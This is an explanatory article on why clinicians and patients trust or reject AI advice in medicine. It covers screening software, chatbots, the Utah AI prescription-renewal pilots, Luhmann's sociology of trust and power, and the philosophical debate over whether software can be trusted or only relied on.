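# Trust in AI-assisted medical decisions: why clinicians and patients accept or reject machine advice

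## What does a doctor or patient hand over to a machine?

Trust in AI-assisted medical decisions is the willingness of clinicians and patients to depend on software for a diagnosis, a risk estimate or treatment advice when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake could do harm. Some of this software applies rules that a pharmacist could read in an afternoon. Much of the newer software learned its task from large collections of examples, and doctors who use it cannot retrace how a particular scan or question led to its answer. People can err by following mistaken advice or by dismissing sound advice. Research on trust draws on sociology, philosophy and the psychology of automation, and much of it aims to explain and reduce these two errors.

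Hospitals usually use AI for decision support, in which software gives a clinician an alert, score, diagnosis or recommendation and the clinician makes the decision. But patients now also consult AI directly, and a few programmes have begun to let software complete a step of care by itself.

### Four kinds of medical AI

The risk alert is the oldest kind of machine advice. Software checks the patient's electronic record (prescriptions, laboratory values, vital signs) and issues a warning when some combination crosses a threshold. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review of thirty years of research, describes the early versions as checks on doses and drug interactions, with fixed rules and no measure of their own uncertainty. Newer versions use a statistical model to estimate the probability of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening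 reaction to infection. Alerts have a poor reputation among the people who receive them. They are frequent, many are irrelevant, and clinicians override a large share of the warnings about medication.

An image reader analyses an X-ray, a CT scan or a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and produces a score, a mark over a suspicious spot or a diagnostic category. Most officially authorised products are of this type. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. The list shows which products may be sold, not how many hospitals use them.

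The third kind is the large language model (LLM) for clinicians, an AI system that produces text. The most widely reported American example is OpenEvidence. According to DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, a clinician types a question, often with a description of the patient, and gets a written answer with citations to the medical literature. Developers can test an image reader on its one task, but doctors can ask an LLM anything, so no test can cover all the questions they will ask.

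Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, reports on 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, above all treatment, accounted for 51.9% of queries. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, which matters for trust because a cardiologist asking about skin disease is poorly equipped to notice a wrong answer.

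Patients use chatbots of their own, some general and some built for health. They choose what to type in, such as symptoms, a laboratory result or a diagnosis that the doctor explained too fast. The chatbot returns an explanation, a list of possible causes or advice on whether to seek care. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a similar total from a separate poll, 32% over the past year.

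### How well the tools perform

The answer depends on the product, because results for one don't transfer well to another. Breast screening has some of the strongest evidence. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the full results of the first randomised trial of AI within a national screening programme. Screening with AI support found more of the clinically relevant cancers without a higher rate of false positives. The trial tested radiologists working with software, so these results can't be credited to the software alone.

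Results for LLMs are more mixed. In one benchmark, ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the case required. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, then gave the same 60 short case descriptions, written by clinicians, to OpenEvidence, which tended to err towards caution. Both products write fluent medical prose, so a reader could not tell from the writing which was more likely to send home a patient having a heart attack. Written cases are also more clear-cut than real patients, and developers revise these products so often that any such figure may come from a version no longer on sale.

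Clinicians have adopted AI tools for paperwork faster than those for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), only 17% of doctors used AI to assist with diagnosis.

### Degrees of delegation

How much a person hands over depends more on the rules for using the software than on the software itself. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three levels of authority: the software may raise an alert, make a recommendation that a human reviews, or act within narrow limits under continued supervision. They want each move to a higher level to depend on evidence gathered at the level below. Breast screening programmes have tried similar image-reading software in different roles, so the levels of authority there can be divided more finely.

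In much of Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram separately, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. This double reading works well but requires many specialists. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, put the British shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30%, which largely explains why screening programmes are interested in handing over some of the work.

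A clinician hands over the least when the output is advice they can ignore. For example, a doctor can read an OpenEvidence answer and then do something else. The mammography equivalent is an overlay. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* includes two studies in which radiologists could call up heat maps and scores during a routine reading, with no cut-off that required them to act.

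When software acts as a second reader, it replaces one of the two radiologists, and its result counts whether or not the remaining radiologist finds it persuasive. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* describes a British test of this arrangement on 115,973 scans from 2015 and 2016. The scans were old, so the software's results did not affect any woman's care. In the most common design, a second specialist arbitrates when the radiologist and the software disagree. A simpler design drops the arbitrator and recalls the woman for further tests if either the radiologist or the software finds the scan abnormal, so the radiologist can no longer overrule a false alarm.

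In triage, the software determines how much human attention each case gets. The Capital Region of Denmark has used it this way in routine breast cancer screening since November 2021. According to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, a commercial system there assigns each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on the probability of cancer. If a woman with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist has the chance to catch it.

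At the last degree, the software acts without review. In screening, it clears a low-risk scan as normal and no radiologist sees it. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial of this by Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Spain, with 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI strategy, but the researchers ran standard double reading in parallel on the same women, so radiologists still read every scan. For chest X-rays, the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that software could clear 42.3% of images by itself on average, with a sensitivity of 97.8%, meaning it missed about two of every hundred abnormal images.

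Outside imaging, the best-known attempt is in Utah. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic to let AI renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind in the country to be approved by a state. The plan loosens supervision in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*. A clinician oversees the first 250 renewals, the company then checks 10% of cases, and after that it samples at random. The list of 191 drugs excludes narcotics, stimulants and injectables.

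The programme was somewhat less autonomous than its reputation suggested, because doctors were still reviewing the software's work during the first five months, the results of which came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to slides from the State of Utah, the disagreements were generally mild in risk, and one drug has since come off the list. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and a doctor's agreement is weaker evidence than a patient's outcome. The experiment has expanded without better evidence. By October, Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counted four such pilots in the state, run by four companies.

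### Who depends on whom

A hospital patient depends on the clinician to notice when the software is wrong. The clinician needs enough time and information to do that, and both come largely from the hospital, which typically picks the product, decides where its output appears and sets the pace of work. The hospital in turn depends on the developer, which knows what data the software learned from, how it performed in tests and what changed in the last update.

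Developers also depend on others, both for funding and for catching mistakes. OpenEvidence is free to doctors and funded by advertising from drug and device companies, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). This funding doesn't prove that the answers are biased, but a doctor who asks which drug to prescribe can't rule out bias from what's on the screen. A company that sells an image reader as decision support relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes, so the product's safety depends partly on their work.

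In principle, regulators oversee all of them. In practice, a regulator often judges a product by the developer's own figures, as Utah did at first, before it sought outside validation of Doctronic's data. Regulators can also choose not to apply existing rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Patients in the pilot therefore depend on the terms of an agreement between a state office and a company instead of the usual licensing law.

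Someone still has to pay when a patient is harmed. In a parallel agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs, the Utah Department of Commerce waived certain licensing enforcement but left harmed patients' legal remedies intact. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not worked out how to divide the blame, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic carries its own AI malpractice insurance.

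When a patient uses a chatbot, most of this chain is missing. Only the patient and the developer remain, and the patient is the only reviewer. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% consider it somewhat helpful. But these people asked because they did not know the answer, so they may not be able to tell whether the information is correct.

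### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness in one mammogram

Suppose a radiologist reads a screening mammogram and puts it in category 2 of BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, meaning a benign finding. The software then shows category 4, a suspicious finding that usually calls for a biopsy. The radiologist must decide whether to keep the first reading or change it.

Trust here is the radiologist's willingness to depend on the software when the truth is uncertain and either mistake would hurt someone. Wong and colleagues adopt a similar definition from organisational research, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Reliance is behaviour, in this case whether the radiologist acts on the category 4. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A radiologist with little trust in the software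 may still change the reading because the clinic is running late and a missed cancer could end in a lawsuit. Another may trust the software highly but keep the category 2 after recognising a scar from an operation that the software had no record of.

Trustworthiness is the degree to which the software, and the people and institutions behind it, deserve trust. It depends on how often the software errs on women like this patient, whether its makers report those errors honestly, and whether anyone checks it after an update. Wong and colleagues distinguish actual from perceived trustworthiness, and the radiologist has only the perception to go on when making a decision. A smooth interface can improve that perception without changing the error rate.

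Once a biopsy or later scans have shown who was right, the radiologist's choice falls into one of four boxes.

| | The software's category was right | The software's category was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist changes the reading** | Justified reliance: the cancer comes to light | Overreliance: a healthy woman has a biopsy |
| **Radiologist keeps the reading** | Underreliance: the cancer goes untreated for now | Justified rejection: the woman goes home |

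Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. The harm each causes depends on whether the clinician or the software suspects disease. If the radiologist had suspected cancer and the software had shown category 2, overreliance would mean a missed tumour and underreliance would mean an unnecessary biopsy.

Both terms describe how a case turned out, not whether the radiologist judged it well. Someone who follows software that is right nineteen times in twenty will sometimes overrely on it, perhaps without having done anything foolish. It is reasonable to ask for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is, both overall and in the case at hand.

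Screening makes it hard for a radiologist to judge how well a program detects cancer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer. A program that labelled every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time but would never find a tumour. A radiologist can therefore work with a program for months and come to think highly of it almost entirely because it agreed on obvious cases where nobody needed help.

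## What is trust for, according to Luhmann, and how does his account fit medicine?

A radiologist who has come to depend on a screening program no longer asks what the program may have missed on each scan. In *Trust and Power*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that trust exists to cut such questions short. The half of the book that deals with trust first appeared in German in 1968. His later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), first published in 1988, gives the word a much narrower meaning. Luhmann died in 1998, so any application of his ideas to today's medical AI is an inference from his terms.

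### More futures than anyone can examine

Luhmann begins by arguing that a person with no trust at all could not even get out of bed, because anything might happen. They could not take precautions either. To lock the front door against burglars, a person has to assume that the lock will work and that the house will still be standing later that day.

Luhmann calls the difficulty complexity, by which he means that the world contains more possibilities than a person or an organisation can respond to. Time adds to it, because the future holds far more possibilities than will ever come about, and people have to decide before they can see which ones do. For example (the example is not Luhmann's), a patient due for a hernia operation could check the surgeon's results, the steriliser's log, the purity of the anaesthetic and the wiring of the monitor before agreeing. Each check would lead to further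 ones, on the people who kept the log or audited the results, and she would never get as far as having the operation.

Trust lets the patient stop inquiring and act as if certain futures will not happen, which leaves few enough to plan around. In the revised translation of *Trust and Power* (2017), Luhmann writes that people "prune the future so as to measure up to the present". The patient may know that the steriliser could still fail, but she no longer lets that possibility delay her decision.

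Luhmann's theory explains why people trust but leaves open whether they should. Misplaced trust saves as much thought as well-placed trust, so a radiologist who accepts a false alarm from the software simplifies their work as much as one who accepts a true alarm. The theory can therefore explain why overreliance is tempting, but it provides no way to detect overreliance.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

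In Luhmann's 1968 book, trust in the broadest sense covers nearly everything that people take for granted. His later essay separates familiarity from trust. Familiarity is the part of the world in which people know their way around, and trust has to develop within it. A patient recognises a waiting room or a prescription form and knows roughly what each is for. Luhmann thought that writing and then printing had permanently changed familiarity, because books store knowledge that most people will never possess, although others use it. In medicine, patients have long acted on knowledge they do not share, and doctors who use the newer software are in a similar position.

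Confidence is the normal attitude to things that could go wrong. When you go for a walk, you know that a car could leave the road and hit you, but you expect that none will. You neglect the possibility because it is rare and because you wouldn't know what else to do. A person with confidence, in this sense, does not consider alternatives.

Trust requires a choice. Luhmann's examples are buying a used car, which may turn out to be a "lemon", and hiring a babysitter, who may turn out to be unreliable. You could keep your money or stay at home, but then you would go without the car or the evening out. Trust also differs from confidence in how people respond when things go wrong. An injured pedestrian, whose confidence was disappointed, blames the driver. The buyer of a lemon may well blame the dealer, but also has to question the decision to buy and may come to regret it.

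Luhmann's account rests on a distinction between danger and risk. A danger threatens people whatever they decide, while a risk is a possible harm that they trace to their own decision. The distinction does not depend on how likely the harm is. In medicine, a stroke is a danger, while possible complications from an operation to prevent one are a risk. The word "risk" is fairly new, and Luhmann suggests that the idea is too. In the Bible the Last Judgement comes as a surprise, but by the late Middle Ages, under the influence of the confessional, people had begun to see it as the predictable result of how they lived.

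The distinction is hard to defend where Luhmann claims that a person who refrains from action runs no risk. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (first published in 1990), Giddens (2016) objects that inaction is often risky, as it is for a patient who refuses an operation and still has a narrowed artery. Luhmann's essay is inconsistent on this point, because near the end he describes risk as future damage that people will attribute to their own "action or omission". This wording suits medicine much better. Once a screening programme exists, a woman who skips her appointment may regard a late-found cancer as partly her own doing, whereas her grandmother would have called it bad luck. A doctor who leaves a good image reader switched off may come to see a missed tumour the same way.

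Luhmann, following the psychologist Morton Deutsch, adds that trust arises only where the possible damage may be greater than the advantage sought. Parents who hire a babysitter, for example, gain an evening out but could lose a child. If the damage would be small, people can calculate and go ahead. By this test, a patient who asks a chatbot whether a changing mole needs a doctor is trusting it, because the patient could save an afternoon but lose their life. Letting the clinic's software suggest an appointment time hardly requires trust.

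Taken literally, though, the condition would exclude some of the clearest cases of trust in a doctor. Someone with leukaemia who agrees to a dangerous treatment risks death in the hope of survival, so the possible harm is no greater than the benefit. Luhmann also gives a looser version, in which people need trust only if they would regret their action after a bad outcome. That version covers the leukaemia patient and, like the rest of his argument, emphasises that the person made a choice.

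Luhmann's medical example is the decision to see a doctor instead of suffering alone. Seeing a doctor may be so obviously sensible that it hardly feels like a decision, but a patient can still regard it as one. Later in the essay, he says that whether the visit reflects unavoidable confidence in the medical system or a risky choice is largely a matter of definition. A patient who compared three surgeons before booking may therefore be making a risky choice, while another who came as a matter of course may be showing confidence in the system.

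### Trust in people and trust in systems

The choice between surgeons concerns particular people. Luhmann's book has a chapter on personal trust and another on system trust, the expectation that an impersonal arrangement such as money or medicine will keep working. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, reconstructs how each comes about. Personal trust grows in steps. One person makes a small gesture that leaves them vulnerable, the other responds well, and each exchange makes the next easier. A family doctor who rings back when she said she would builds trust this way, and a single betrayal can undo it.

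System trust, like the trust people place in money, needs no such exchange. People learn it quickly, from repeated experience that the system works. Morgner notes that Luhmann later preferred to call this attitude "confidence".

Morgner explains why the two behave so differently by asking whether the trusted party has an address. People and organisations have one, so others can complain to them, make demands and set conditions for continuing to trust them. A system such as the economy has no address, and because there is no one to confront, people rarely turn a disappointment into distrust of the whole system. A patient with a bad dentist, for example, usually changes dentists rather than giving up on dentistry. The disadvantage is that system trust is hard to control. Patients can tell when a doctor has let them down, but it is much less clear how they would know that medicine had stopped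 working properly.

Medical AI falls on both sides of Morgner's line, depending on how people meet it. A sepsis score inside the hospital's records has no address as far as the patient is concerned. It is part of the system, and confidence in the hospital covers it. A chatbot replies when a patient writes to it, so the patient may come to expect from it what one expects of a person, although only the company behind it can answer a complaint. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust such a program at all, or can only rely on it.)

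Patients mostly meet medicine through its staff. Giddens uses "expert system" to mean an organised body of technical or professional knowledge, and he calls the places where ordinary people meet its representatives in person "access points". An airline passenger cannot inspect the engines but can be reassured by a calm steward. Similarly, a patient who knows no pharmacology can still judge whether the doctor listens. An expert system can gain or lose trust at its access points.

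Meyer and Ward's interviews give some idea of how much patients care which representative of medicine they see. For *Reworking the sociology of trust* (2009), they interviewed 13 people in Adelaide, aged 32 to 80, who had had a cardiac event or heart surgery, mainly about whether they trusted the advice they got about diet. All 13 said that they trusted their general practitioner, whom they had seen for between three and 50 years. Most did not extend this trust to general practitioners as a class, and some would rather wait for their own than see a stranger. One woman, Ruth, had called out a locum while her heart was fibrillating, and he told her to see her doctor in the morning. She did not want another locum after that, but she would still see anyone at her usual clinic. All the participants came through rehabilitation programmes, so they were unlikely to include people who had abandoned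 medical care.

A doctor who passes on an AI risk score at the access point represents the software as well as the profession, and the patient will probably judge the score by her manner. If she cannot tell whether the score is sound, her calm voice is weaker evidence than the patient supposes. Where software renews a prescription without a doctor, as planned in the Utah pilots, the patient has only a screen to judge by.

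Luhmann thought that good experiences with individuals could protect a system with a poor reputation. People may think poorly of bureaucracy but still find their own doctor, a state employee, careful and considerate. If he was right, hospitals that replace human contact with software may lose this protection, which measures of accuracy do not capture.

### What distrust does

In Meyer and Ward's summary of Luhmann, deciding to trust and deciding to distrust both reduce complexity. Distrust, like trust, rules out possibilities and so lets a person act. A doctor who ignores every alert, for example, has made her work simpler. Judging a tool afresh in each case brings the complexity back, which helps to explain why clinicians may settle into a fixed attitude towards it, favourable or not, even when fresh judgement would serve patients better.

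However, people who distrust one thing must still trust another. The radiologist who dismisses the software's marks still has to rely on something else, perhaps her own eyes or a colleague's warning about the product. She also has to do the work the software would have saved her.

Trust and confidence also fail in different ways. People who lose confidence in a system feel alienated from it but may keep taking part because they see no way out, whereas people who lose trust stop doing things. Luhmann's economic example is wealthy Brazilians who invest in superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians instead of in industry. He also mentions briefly that a lack of trust prevents early medication. He feared a vicious circle in which people who lose confidence stop taking risks, and their withdrawal weakens the system and gives everybody more reason for doubt. The same could happen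 in health care if people who doubt their hospital come late, do badly, and confirm their neighbours' suspicions. Luhmann did not think the circle was inevitable, and he left the conditions that might break it to later research.

### How AI shifts power

People also follow advice they do not trust when someone can make refusal unpleasant. In the second half of *Trust and Power*, which first appeared in German in 1975, Luhmann describes power as a medium that carries decisions from one person to another, not as something a person owns. *Power (Macht)*, an entry in the reference work *Unlocking Luhmann*, explains that one person issues a command which the other is free to refuse and may have no interest in following. The first person therefore attaches a sanction that both would prefer to avoid but that the second fears more. The second person will then probably obey, taking the command as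 a premise for their own action.

Power therefore requires freedom on both sides, because a person who cannot refuse is not obeying. It also works only as long as the threat is not carried out, since anyone who has to impose the sanction has already failed to get the action they wanted. In politics the ultimate sanction is physical force, but an employer who threatens dismissal uses the same mechanism.

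Imagine two hospitals with the same sepsis alert. In the first, a doctor can dismiss it with one click. In the second, she has to type a reason, and a committee reviews her refusal if the patient gets worse. A doctor who acts on the alert in the first hospital probably trusts it at least a little, while one in the second may only want to avoid the committee. Through the software, the managers' choice of alert threshold becomes a premise of her decision, though she may not notice because the alert looks like a medical finding. Measuring trust by how often doctors accept alerts would miss the difference between the two hospitals.

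Some designs go further, and the software's finding is enough by itself to recall a woman for more tests. The screening programme has then taken the decision away from the radiologist. By Luhmann's definition it is not exercising power over the radiologist, because the radiologist has nothing to refuse.

Doctors may lose some of this power over patients too. A doctor who will not renew a prescription until the patient has had a blood test is using power in Luhmann's sense, often for a good reason. A patient who can renew through software avoids this threat, unless the company has programmed the same condition into it. Patients can also bring a chatbot's opinion to an appointment, which makes it easier to question the doctor's. But much of the power doctors lose this way goes to the organisations that set the terms rather than to patients. These include the developer that adjusts a threshold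 in an update and the state office that decides which drugs the software may renew.

These shifts are inferences from Luhmann's definitions and from how the tools work, not measurements. In *Unlocking the treasure trove*, Kroeger (2019) reviews five themes in Luhmann's work on trust, including how trust relates to power, and finds that researchers have taken up some of his ideas on each but left others largely unexplored.

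### When the patient learns about the AI

Luhmann argues that confidence can turn into trust once people can avoid the relation involved, or believe they can. Elections turn some political confidence into trust because voters can choose whom to support. Trust can also turn back into confidence if voters decide that the ballot makes no difference. Money can call for both attitudes, since people need confidence to use it at all and trust to invest it in one business rather than another.

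Suppose a woman has a mammogram in a programme where software acts as the second reader, and nobody has told her. She expects a competent reading, and that expectation covers the software. In Luhmann's terms she has confidence in the software rather than trust, because she has not considered any alternative to it. If the clinic then tells her about the software and offers two human readers instead, she has to trust whichever option she picks, because either could go badly. Neither Luhmann nor Morgner discusses this kind of disclosure, but the rule about avoidable relations applies to it directly.

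The clinic might also tell her about the software but offer no alternative. She can then no longer take the reading for granted, but she has no choice about it either. She does not fit well into Luhmann's categories. Meyer and Ward offer a category that fits her, dependence, which, unlike trust, does not imply a choice. They drew the distinction from what their heart patients said about emergencies. One patient, Bob, told them "You don't have a choice", then added that you still have to trust. Cindy, 65, said she still trusted the doctor who had overlooked her heart attack, although she had heard stories about him. He was the only doctor who worked on Sundays. Meyer and Ward leave open whether patients like Cindy trusted or merely depended, and the patients themselves may not be able to tell.

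| What the patient knows | Can she avoid the software? | Her attitude | If the software misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about it | The question does not arise | Confidence | She blames the clinic |
| The clinic uses it | Yes | Trust, if she accepts it | She may also regret her own choice |
| The clinic uses it | No | Dependence | She blames the clinic, and may resent having had no say |

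Luhmann came close to describing the last row. He wrote that nobody can opt out of the large systems of modern society, and that a person who dislikes them can only feel unhappy and complain. But he discussed this as a problem of confidence and did not name it separately.

The second row shows a drawback of disclosure for patients. They receive information and a choice, but also part of the blame if things go wrong. A hospital could even offer the choice so that patients share the blame. Luhmann makes a related complaint about political and economic liberalism, which he says stresses individual choice and overlooks how much confidence people still need to take part at all. The woman who asks for two human readers still depends on the X-ray machine, the laboratory and the training of both radiologists, and she was given no choice about those.

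Not telling patients about the use of AI also carries a risk. Luhmann observed that both trust and confidence can collapse suddenly after a symbolic event, such as the discovery that scientists falsified data to get a spectacular result. A patient who reads in a newspaper that her hospital has used AI on her scans for years might lose trust in the same way, even if the software had performed well. The theory does not predict how many patients would, but researchers have begun to run experiments on how people respond to disclosure.

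### Can anyone test the account?

Sociologists who want testable claims have reason to be impatient with Luhmann, who offers descriptions in a vocabulary he invented. Morgner and King, who edited the 2017 translation and admire his work, concede that it seems to lack explanations that research could show to be false, as Karl Popper demanded. They say his work was poorly received in English-speaking sociology partly because it is abstract and hard to reconcile with accepted research methods. Luhmann also left his theory of trust unfinished. His interest moved from action to communication, and by the 1990s his books barely mentioned trust.

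In the preface to his book on trust, Luhmann called the gap between theory and empirical work inevitable but not unbridgeable. He wrote the first edition at an institute for empirical research in Dortmund. In his later essay, he warned that a conceptual distinction "is not yet an empirical theory".

Morgner and King offer a bolder defence, arguing that every research method filters reality and that more rigorous methods usually let less of it through. That may be so, but the argument would excuse any untestable theory, including bad ones. It is more useful to see how the ideas can be applied. Morgner uses them to explain the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, where dissidents built up small circles of personal trust and, in countries such as Poland, drew on the confidence people still had in the churches. He uses the case to illustrate how the two kinds of trust interact, so it doesn't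 test whether they do.

The later *Trust and society* (2018) reinterprets trust as a medium that connects face-to-face interaction, organisations and society. It proposes a framework for empirical research and tries it out in a brief case study of southern Italy. It also questions the common belief that more trust makes a better society, because cooperation can lead to stagnation. Kroeger maintains that researchers can use Luhmann's insights about trust without accepting his theory of social systems, which removes much of the abstractness critics object to.

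Medical AI would allow a fairly direct test of Luhmann's claim that people blame themselves more for a bad outcome when they had a choice. Researchers could describe a screening programme to volunteers, telling a random half that they can decline the software and the rest that they cannot. All would then read that the software had missed a cancer. If the two groups blamed themselves equally, Luhmann's distinction between confidence and trust would lose much of its value for medicine.

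The greatest obstacle is Luhmann's own remark that a visit to the doctor can count as confidence or trust, largely as a matter of definition. A defender of his account could use it to explain away any result. To prevent this, the researchers would have to ask the volunteers before the bad news whether they had thought about alternatives, and classify them by their answers. They should also analyze trust in people separately from trust in systems. *Trust in the face of uncertainty* advises against including both in the same empirical analysis, because trusting a person and trusting an institution are probably quite different experiences. By that standard, a survey that asks whether people "trust AI in health care" may mix their views of a program, a company and a doctor.

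### Who is in a position to trust?

Luhmann wrote about trust mostly as if it were the same for everyone. Health sociologists object that his theory overlooks how class, age and past experience of medical care affect a person's willingness to trust. Meyer and Ward designed their study partly in response, recruiting from 13 suburbs to get a spread of incomes and including age, sex and personal experience among the things that might affect trust. However, their 13 interviews are too few to show whether richer and poorer patients differ, and the findings they report do not compare them. Bad experiences of care also did not always lead to distrust. Cindy and a man called George had both needed heart surgery after medical errors, and both still said that they trusted doctors and the medical system.

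The theory does allow for such differences. Luhmann wrote that trust and distrust develop from local surroundings and personal experience, and that people judge risk very differently. In the earlier book he also accepted that readiness to trust varies with personality. But his account doesn't explain these differences, and it wouldn't help a hospital predict which of its patients will be wary of a new system, or why.

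His definition of trust also strengthens the objection. If trust requires an alternative, a patient's money and circumstances partly determine whether she can trust at all. A patient who can pay for a second reading by a human specialist may choose to accept the software's result, while one with the same scan and no savings can only depend on it. Both might answer "yes" to a survey question about whether they trust the hospital's AI.

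## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers would tell both patients that the survey question is confused, because software is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. Others think the question makes sense, at least as a question about the people behind the software. Everyday speech gives the question some support but can't settle the matter. As Viehoff (2023) observes, people readily say that they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or that they don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to do the floor properly. But people also say that a car doesn't want to start, without meaning that it has desires.

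An invented case makes the rival answers easier to compare. A man has a CT scan of his lungs. The hospital's software marks nothing, and the radiologist reports a clear scan. Ten months later he learns that he has cancer and that the tumour was visible on the first scan, and he asks who let him down.

### Betrayal and malfunction

Much of the debate starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that the moral philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier notes that people cannot guard everything they care about, such as her stamp collection and rubber tree, which somebody else has to look after when she travels. Someone who trusts the caretaker depends on that person's good will, not just on their regular habits. They can therefore feel betrayed if the caretaker fails them, whereas someone who only relied on the caretaker can only be disappointed.

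The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with an alarm clock. When the clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* contrasts a bridge that collapses with a colleague who lets someone down, and explains that betrayal requires a commitment that somebody made and could have kept. A machine can malfunction without any such commitment.

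A program can miss a tumour without malfunctioning. If its makers report that it misses two abnormal scans in every hundred, it is working as described when it misses one of those two. Similarly, a careful radiologist who overlooks a faint shadow has made a mistake but has not necessarily betrayed the patient.

### Hatherley's case against trust in AI

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares a burglar with a patient. Stan, the burglar, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month and relies on her to do so again. Brendan has a chronic illness, and his pain has become worse. He makes an appointment with Dr Smith, who has treated him for 15 years, confident that she can help. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on, since Stan would have no grounds for complaint if Jane stayed at home.

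Hatherley's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting someone takes more than expecting them to perform well. It also takes a belief that they have the right motives, such as good will, or a judgement that they ought to do what one is counting on them to do.
2. AI systems have no motives.
3. AI systems cannot have obligations either, because it makes no sense to blame them when they fail.
4. People can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

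Hatherley supports the claim about motives by citing the political theorist Russell Hardin, who wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it tried to serve his interests. To support the claim about obligations, Hatherley imagines that an AI system's wrong diagnosis leads to an avoidable death. People would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the system, so trusting the system would be like trusting the sun to rise. Hatherley therefore thinks that the European Union's expert group on AI, which published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, should have written about reliable AI instead.

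By this reasoning, the software failed the man with cancer only in the way a faulty thermometer might have, and only a person or an organisation could have let him down.

Hatherley's concern about doctors also rests on the claim that they ought to defer to AI if it becomes more accurate than they are at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatment. Patients would then depend on software for the judgements that matter most to them, and in Hatherley's view they cannot trust software. This loss of trust could do practical harm, since patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek help, reveal embarrassing facts and keep to a treatment. Hatherley accepts that little would change if AI remained a tool like the stethoscope.

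Nickel (2022) points out in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence* that the second argument hardly depends on the first. Even if patients could trust software, a very accurate program might still draw their trust away from doctors. The second argument has a gap, though. A doctor who defers to software about whether a shadow is cancer must still help the patient decide whether an operation is worth the risk, and the patient needs the doctor's good will for that.

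Whether good will would be enough is an open question. In *Artificial intelligence and the ongoing need for empathy, compassion and trust*, Kerasidou (2020) argues that patients make themselves vulnerable to doctors because they believe in both the doctors' skill and their motives. If machines supply the skill, patients may stop seeing doctors as experts they need to trust. Kerasidou allows that this could turn out well, making doctor and patient partners and leaving the patient less vulnerable. Most writers seem to expect doctors to keep a central place. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found a strong emphasis on the human doctor as irreplaceable, partly because of empathy and loyalty. But the review summarizes what authors have argued, so it can't show what patients will do.

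Hatherley also deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, so his argument doesn't apply to a patient who knows nothing about the software but trusts the hospital to have chosen it well.

### Trusting people through a machine

Nickel agrees that software has no good will but thinks clinicians can trust it in a weaker sense. In his account, trusting something means being disposed to give it discretion over a matter of value because one expects that it will, and should, do the job well. He takes the idea of discretion from the legal scholar H. L. A. Hart, who used it to mean the authority to answer a question that no principle formulated beforehand can settle. By that standard, an alert with fixed dose limits has almost no discretion, while image-reading software that sorts suspicious shadows from harmless ones has a good deal.

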